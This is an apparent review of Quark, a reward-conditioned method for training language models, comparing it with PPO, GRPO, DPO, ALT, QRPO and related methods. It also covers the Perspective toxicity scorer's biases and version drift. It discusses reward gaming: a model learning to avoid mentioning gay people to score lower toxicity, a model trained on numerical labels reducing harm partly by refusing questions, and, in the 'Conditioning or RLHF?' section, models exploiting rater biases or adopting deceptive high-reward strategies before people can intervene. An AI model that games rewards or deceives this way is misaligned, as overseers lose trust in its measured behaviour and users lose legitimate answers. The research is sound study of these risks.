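In all three experiments, Quark was trained on the same score that was later used to evaluate it. This may explain part of its lead over DExperts, whose helper models learned toxicity from comments that people had labelled for a competition run by Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective. It matters little for the comparison with PPO, which was trained on the same rewards as Quark.

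A more serious worry is that Quark also learns the scorer's mistakes. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and collected its known faults. An early version rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Perspective also overrates the toxicity of African American English, flags reclaimed slurs too often, and misses hatred that a reader must infer from context. They argue that when the same tool trains and grades a model, these errors go unnoticed because the test contains them too. For example, a model that learned never to mention gay people could earn a higher reward in training and then a better test result.

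Lu and colleagues concede that their models "inherit the biases and limitations of the API", and they expect Quark to improve as classifiers do. They cite the human ratings as confirmation that the output is less toxic. The ratings are useful evidence because the raters did not rely on Perspective, and they favoured Quark over GPT-2 on both datasets. But a rater who picks the less rude of two texts cannot tell whether a model has stopped mentioning a group of people or avoids a dialect. Testing for that would require prompts about particular groups or in particular dialects, and a comparison of the model's output before and after training.

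### A changing scorer

Perspective's scores also change over time, because Jigsaw retrains the service without offering access to earlier versions. When Pozzobon, Ermiş and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, the number of prompts that counted as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. Many of the changes were corrections. For example, the score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, dropped from 0.87 to 0.01.

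This affects the toxicity table, because Lu and colleagues scored Quark and PPO between January and May 2022 but copied most of the other results from 2021. If Perspective had already become more lenient by then, Quark and PPO had an unfair advantage. Pozzobon and colleagues rescored texts from the other five systems in the table (GPT-2, PPLM, GeDi, DExperts and DAPT), but not from Quark or PPO. DAPT came out less toxic relative to the others than before, while the other four kept their relative positions. The average maximum toxicity of a sixth method, UDDIA, fell from 0.332 to 0.236 within months of its publication, although its texts had not changed.

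The clearest figures for Quark come from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, who retested its released model between September and November 2023. Average maximum toxicity fell from 0.196 to 0.148, and toxicity probability fell from 0.035 to 0.018. The drop in average maximum toxicity is more than twice the 0.022 gap between Quark and PPO in the original test. Lu and colleagues' comparison with PPO is still valid because they scored both methods in the same few months, but comparing Quark's 2022 score with a newer method's 2023 score is not. Abadal Lloret and colleagues updated Quark's figures for RealToxicityPrompts but kept PPO's old ones, so their table cannot show whether Quark still outperformed PPO.

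Rescoring raises a further difficulty for methods that train on Perspective. *Reward-Augmented Decoding* (2023), a study of a later steering method, rescored all the other systems' texts but kept the 2022 figures for PPO and Quark. Its reason, that a changed API would have produced different trained models, is correct, but the comparison mixed old scores with new ones, this time probably to Quark's disadvantage. Rescoring the released model's text measures its toxicity by the newer standard, but Quark would have to be retrained to find out how well it does with the newer reward.

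Jigsaw will close Perspective after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Researchers outside Jigsaw already cannot repeat the 2022 experiment exactly, because they cannot call the 2022 version of Perspective. After the closure, they will not be able to repeat it even approximately with the live service. Stored scores cannot replace the service, because Quark's training needs more than a million scores for text the model has just written.

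Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts, including some from RealToxicityPrompts and WritingPrompts. They collected the scores between May and August 2026 and recommend them only as a fixed reference for historical comparison. Researchers could train an open classifier to imitate the archived scores and use it as Quark's reward, but it would imitate the 2026 version of Perspective, including its biases. For new evaluations, Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, or open classifiers whose weights anyone can keep. *On the Low-Rank Parametrization of Reward Models for Controlled Language Generation* (2024) scored its detoxified models with both Perspective and an open classifier and found the same relative results, which is some evidence that results can hold after switching classifiers.

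The closure does not affect the other two experiments, because the sentiment classifier is a public model and anyone can compute the diversity reward from its formula.

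## Quark among the ways to train on reward

Methods for training a language model on reward differ most in what they do with a completion that scores badly. PPO lowers its probability, simpler methods discard it, and Quark trains on it as an example of text with a low reward label. The methods also differ in the data they need and in how many models must run during training.

### Four families

PPO belongs to the policy-gradient methods, which raise or lower the probability of each sampled completion according to its reward. In 2024 researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a variant without a value network, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of completions for each prompt, and each completion i gets an advantage, the number that sets how strongly training pushes its probability up or down:

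A_i = (r_i − group mean) / group standard deviation

If one of four completions solves a maths problem and scores 1 while the others score 0, GRPO gives the correct one an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. It compares completions only with others for the same prompt, so a hard prompt doesn't count against its completions, unlike in Quark, which sorts completions from different prompts together. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls it one of the strongest methods that train on fresh samples, especially for mathematics.

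For a preferred completion y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO's loss is

−log σ( β log [ pθ(y⁺|x) / p0(y⁺|x) ] − β log [ pθ(y⁻|x) / p0(y⁻|x) ] )

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. DPO needs no separate reward function and no new samples. However, the loss depends only on the gap between the two completions. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, point out that training often lowers the probability of both, which moves probability to text outside the data. If both completions are good, DPO still pushes one of them down. Large developers have used it all the same: Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO, sampling from the latest model each time.

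RAFT and ReST, both from 2023, fine-tune a model on its best samples. RAFT generates several completions per prompt and trains on the one with the highest reward. ReST trains on every sample above a reward threshold and raises the threshold in stages. Lu and colleagues tested a similar version of Quark, which trained only on the best quantile and used no reward tokens, and it reduced toxicity less than the full method did. Later results for a single round of such filtering are mixed. It raised the score of Luo and colleagues' model on mathematics from 27.0% to 30.4%, but in Matrenok and colleagues' programming test, training on correct solutions alone lowered the pass rate from 20.9% to 18.8%.

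Quark is a form of reward-conditioned training. SteerLM, another such method, which Nvidia researchers introduced in 2023, first trains a model to predict human ratings of attributes such as helpfulness and humour. It then labels each training response with its predicted ratings, and users choose the ratings they want. Korbak and colleagues added labels during pretraining instead, marking each stretch of text with a token for good or bad. Their models produced less unwanted text than models that were pretrained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned on feedback, as Quark's are.

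| Method | Data | Other models in training | Use of bad samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | New completions with scores | Reward function, original model, value network | Lowers their probability |
| GRPO | Groups of new completions with scores | Reward function, original model | Lowers the probability of those below the group mean |
| DPO | Pairs with a preferred completion | Original model | Lowers their probability relative to the preferred one |
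| RAFT, ReST | The model's completions with scores | Reward function | Leaves them out |
| Quark | A growing pool of completions with scores | Reward function, original model | Teaches them under a low label |
| SteerLM | Responses with attribute ratings | Attribute predictor | Teaches them under low ratings |
| Conditional pretraining | Pretraining text with scores | Reward function | Teaches them under the token for bad |

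In 2022, one of Quark's advantages over PPO was that it didn't need a value network. GRPO has since removed that advantage, because it needs the same models as Quark. It also avoids a drawback of Quark, which leaves the model able to produce toxic text when given the low-reward label.

### Later tests against PPO

Lu, Brahman and colleagues (2023), a group that includes several of Quark's authors, compared the two optimisers again in *Inference-Time Policy Adapters (IPA)*. They wanted to steer models too large or too closed to fine-tune, so they left the large model unchanged and trained a smaller adapter model to run alongside it. At each step, the system multiplies the two models' probabilities for each possible next token and rescales the products to sum to one. The adapter can therefore suppress a word to which the large model gives a high probability. They trained adapters for GPT-2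 large with Quark, PPO and NLPO, a variant of PPO.

| Algorithm | Average maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | 0.138 | 0.031 | 11.94 |
| PPO | 0.125 | 0.029 | 12.47 |
| NLPO | 0.136 | 0.032 | 12.13 |

This time PPO had lower toxicity and Quark had better fluency, while Dist-2 was 0.80 for all three. PPO's lead of 0.013 in average maximum toxicity is smaller than Quark's 0.022 lead in 2022, and neither comparison has error bars. The two methods probably perform about equally well on this task, with the order depending on setup and tuning.

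Another of the adapter experiments tested Quark on a task unrelated to toxicity. GPT-3 had to write a sentence containing given keywords in a given order, which a program can check. It succeeded 37% of the time by itself and 89% with an adapter trained by Quark, compared with 85% for GPT-4. Human raters gave GPT-4's sentences a slightly higher overall score, 2.96 out of 3, compared with 2.88 for GPT-3 with the adapter.

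ALT, a method from Abadal Lloret and colleagues, replaces Quark's reward tokens with words that describe each grade of toxicity, such as "nontoxic" and "slightly toxic". GPT-2 already associates these words with kinds of text, whereas it must learn what a new token means during training. Average maximum toxicity was 0.082 for ALT and 0.148 for Quark's released model, both scored in 2023.

They also report that ALT reduced toxicity by 62% compared with PPO. That figure comes from comparing ALT's 2023 score with PPO's 2022 score of 0.218, which came from an older version of Perspective. If the update had lowered PPO's score in the same proportion as Quark's, PPO would have scored about 0.165, and the reduction would be about 50%.

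In their second experiment, they used Quark to train GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences, a kind of reward that the Quark paper had left to future work. They had to alter Quark to sort the completions for each prompt separately.

| Model | Reward-model score | Wins against PPO, judged by GPT-4 | Average length | Training prompts |
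|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.89 | – | 31 | – |
| PPO | 3.38 | – | 68 | 116,000 |
| Modified Quark | 3.52 | 36% | 49 | 19,000 |
| ALT | 3.58 | 50% | 46 | 19,000 |

The reward model rated Quark's summaries above PPO's, but GPT-4 rated them below. GPT-4's ratings may be biased towards longer answers, and PPO's summaries were the longest. Length cannot be the whole explanation, because ALT's summaries were shorter than Quark's and GPT-4 rated them about as highly as PPO's. Over-optimising the reward doesn't explain the result either, since ALT reached a higher reward than Quark. The remaining difference is that ALT uses the word "Excellent" as its label, while Quark uses an invented token. If that is the cause, familiar words help the model generalise in ways that the reward score barely reflects, but one training run per method is weak evidence.

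The ALT paper says that ALT matches PPO with about 20% of the samples, but that figure refers to prompts. The model wrote 96 completions for each prompt, nearly two million over ten rounds, and training then used ten per prompt. PPO would have had to generate 17 completions for each of its prompts to produce as many. The PPO model was a ready-made one from the group CarperAI, so the comparison doesn't show what PPO could do with the same number of completions.

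A third experiment, on dialogue, compared labels written in words with numerical labels like SteerLM's. Abadal Lloret and colleagues trained one 2.8-billion-parameter model on labels such as "Harmless and very helpful" and another on labels such as "harmful:0,helpful:2". With words, the number of responses in the best category rose by 49% and the number of harmful ones fell by half. The model with numerical labels also became less harmful, but partly by refusing questions or answering something else. The numerical method was an adaptation of SteerLM, so the result is stronger evidence about the form of the label than about Nvidia's original system.

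### Conditioning or RLHF?

Some AI safety researchers have preferred conditioning for reasons that benchmark scores don't capture. In a late 2022 Alignment Forum post, *Take 13: RLHF bad, conditioning good*, Charlie Steiner argued that RLHF pushes a model towards the highest score it can get, even if that means exploiting the raters' biases. A model conditioned on a good rating, Steiner argued, instead learns to reproduce the whole range of text that earns such a rating, so its output should be more varied. One can also ask it for a score that is high but still ordinary. This idea comes from the quantilizer, a proposed AI design that picks at random among the better ordinary actions instead of searching for the single best one.

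The formulas partly support this. With a KL penalty in the reward, the ideal model under PPO generates each completion with probability proportional to p0(y|x) · exp(r/β). If GPT-2 generates two completions equally often, their rewards are 0.99 and 0.90, and β is 0.05, that model generates the first about six times as often as the second. If both completions fall in the top fifth, Quark's ideal model generates them equally often, because they get the same label and Quark trains on the label rather than the exact reward.

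Repeated exploration weakens the argument for Quark, because the top token comes to stand for scores that GPT-2's own text would rarely get. Steiner concedes that conditioning exploits raters more as the requested score becomes more extreme. Steiner also expects conditioning to perform worse, because it is harder for the model to learn.

Steiner points to a scheme by Sam Marks, described in *safety considerations for online generative modeling*, for improving a conditioned model without extreme targets. An agent learns first from human demonstrations, then also from its own attempts, and always aims for a fixed percentile of the rewards so far, such as the 95th. Quark's loop is much the same, with the top fifth as the target. The hope is that the agent would be slow to adopt a deceptive strategy that earned a high reward, because the strategy would at first look unlike nearly everything in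 the data, and that people would therefore have time to intervene.

Quark lacks two of the conditions for this benefit. The scheme starts from demonstrations of safe behaviour, whereas Quark starts from whatever GPT-2 writes. The post also suggests slowing the drift by keeping a fixed share of human examples in the data, perhaps half, but in Quark's toxicity run the original model's completions fall to about 6% of the pool.

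A commenter under Steiner's post doubted that conditioning preserves variety, because text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to imitate highly rated samples without reinforcement learning, still tended to give the same few answers. Steiner replied that training on ratings of a model's own outputs might have amounted to a reinforcement-learning step, but had never seen anyone check a conditioned model for the problem. Quark provides a partial check, and its Dist-2 equalled PPO's in the 2022 toxicity experiment and again with the adapters. Dist-2 could miss similar content in different wording, but these results show no sign of the extra variety that Steiner expected.

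Conditioning on reward and RLHF are also closer than the dispute suggests. The post on online generative modelling includes a proof that a conditioned model can reproduce the ideal result of RLHF exactly. To do this, the user draws a target reward at random, favouring high rewards in proportion to exp(R), and conditions the model on it. The same trained model can behave like a quantilizer or like a KL-penalised optimiser, depending on how the user picks the target. Much of the safety argument is therefore about that choice, and a developer who wants the highest reward can still condition the model on it.

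A conditioned model has few or no examples to learn from when its target is rare or absent in the training data. Decision Transformer scored badly in the Qbert game, where its target was about five times the highest total in the training data. The extreme target may not have caused the failure, but the model had no examples of totals that high. Quark avoids this problem across the pool as a whole, since the top quantile always contains a fifth of the examples, though individual prompts may have none there. Quark's labels are relative, so they can't specify anything better than the current top group, and progress depends on exploration.

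### Feedback in sentences

Abadal Lloret and colleagues tested whether full sentences of criticism would work even better than labels like "Excellent", which appear to work better than invented tokens. They trained a model on the Reddit summaries with free-form comments from GPT-3.5, but its reward score was 2.82, just below the starting model's 2.89. They suspect the problem was the comments, which sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary.

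Luo and colleagues had more success in 2025 with what they call a feedback-conditional policy. A model answers a question, GPT-5-nano comments on the answer, and the first model trains to produce that answer with the comment placed before the question. In a second stage the model writes new answers conditioned on favourable comments, receives fresh comments on them and trains again. The ideal model after the first stage is

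pθ(y | x, c) ∝ p0(y | x) · P(c | x, y)

where P(c | x, y) is the probability that answer y draws comment c. If c is a quantile label instead of a sentence, this probability is 1 or 0, and the formula becomes the filter that Quark learns in its first round. It has the same gap as well, since it defines the ideal model only for comments that could occur in training.

The method's first stage raised Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0% to 28.8%, less than the 30.4% from fine-tuning on correct answers alone. The second stage raised it to 38.7%, about the same as GRPO's 38.4%. As in Quark, nearly all the gain came from new samples conditioned on the best label.

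The method still relied on correct answers in the experiment, although Luo and colleagues present it as free of verifiers, programs that check whether an answer is right. GPT-5-nano was given the reference answer when it wrote its comments, and the first stage used only questions on which the model had given both right and wrong answers. The experiment shows that sentences can carry a correctness signal about as well as GRPO's numbers do. It doesn't show whether comments from people who don't know the answer would work.

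The bad samples had the same effect as in Quark. After the first stage, the model solved 68.5% of one benchmark's problems when conditioned on a favourable comment and 17.1% when conditioned on a harsh one. It had solved 63.8% before training. Using sentences also created a new problem, because when the favourable comments included praise for concision, the model wrote shorter answers, received more of that praise and shortened its answers further. This continued until Luo and colleagues removed comments about length.

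The survey *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) groups ALT with the feedback-conditional policy and warns that such models may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. It describes the training target as a revised answer, but in both methods the target is the original answer that received the feedback. ALT explicitly builds on Quark. The feedback-conditional policy also resembles Quark, but Luo and colleagues cite neither Quark nor ALT.

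### Quantiles without labels

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO) also replaces a reward with its rank, Quark's other main idea, but for a different purpose. The ideal model under a KL penalty is p0(y|x) · exp(r/β) / Z(x), where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing Z(x) directly would require summing over every possible text. DPO avoids this by comparing two completions of the same prompt, so that Z(x) cancels out.

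Matrenok and colleagues make Z(x) easy to compute instead. They replace each reward by R_q, the share of the original model's completions of the same prompt that score no higher. Whatever the original rewards looked like, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for the original model's own completions, provided ties are rare. Z is then the same for every prompt:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β (exp(1/β) − 1)

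QRPO can train the model on one completion at a time by minimising the squared difference between β log [ pθ(y|x) / p0(y|x) ] and R_q − β log Z. With β = 0.1, β log Z is about 0.77, so at the start of training, completions above the 77th percentile of reward become more likely and the rest become less likely. QRPO needs no reward token, and training on bad samples makes the model less likely to write bad text instead of teaching it to write such text when given a low-reward token.

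Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method they compared. On LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes, QRPO raised Llama 8B's pass rate from 20.9% to 32.7%, while DPO raised it to 30.2%. In chat, QRPO did best with Llama but roughly tied with the best other methods with Mistral 7B. They estimated the ranks with little compute, using one to three reference completions per prompt for their best chat models. They did not compare QRPO with PPO or GRPO, or cite Quark.

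QRPO ranks every completion against the original model's output, so once the trained model has improved greatly, nearly all its completions rank near the top and the ranks barely distinguish them. Quark avoids this problem because its quantiles move during training. For QRPO, Matrenok and colleagues suggest training in rounds and replacing the reference model each time.
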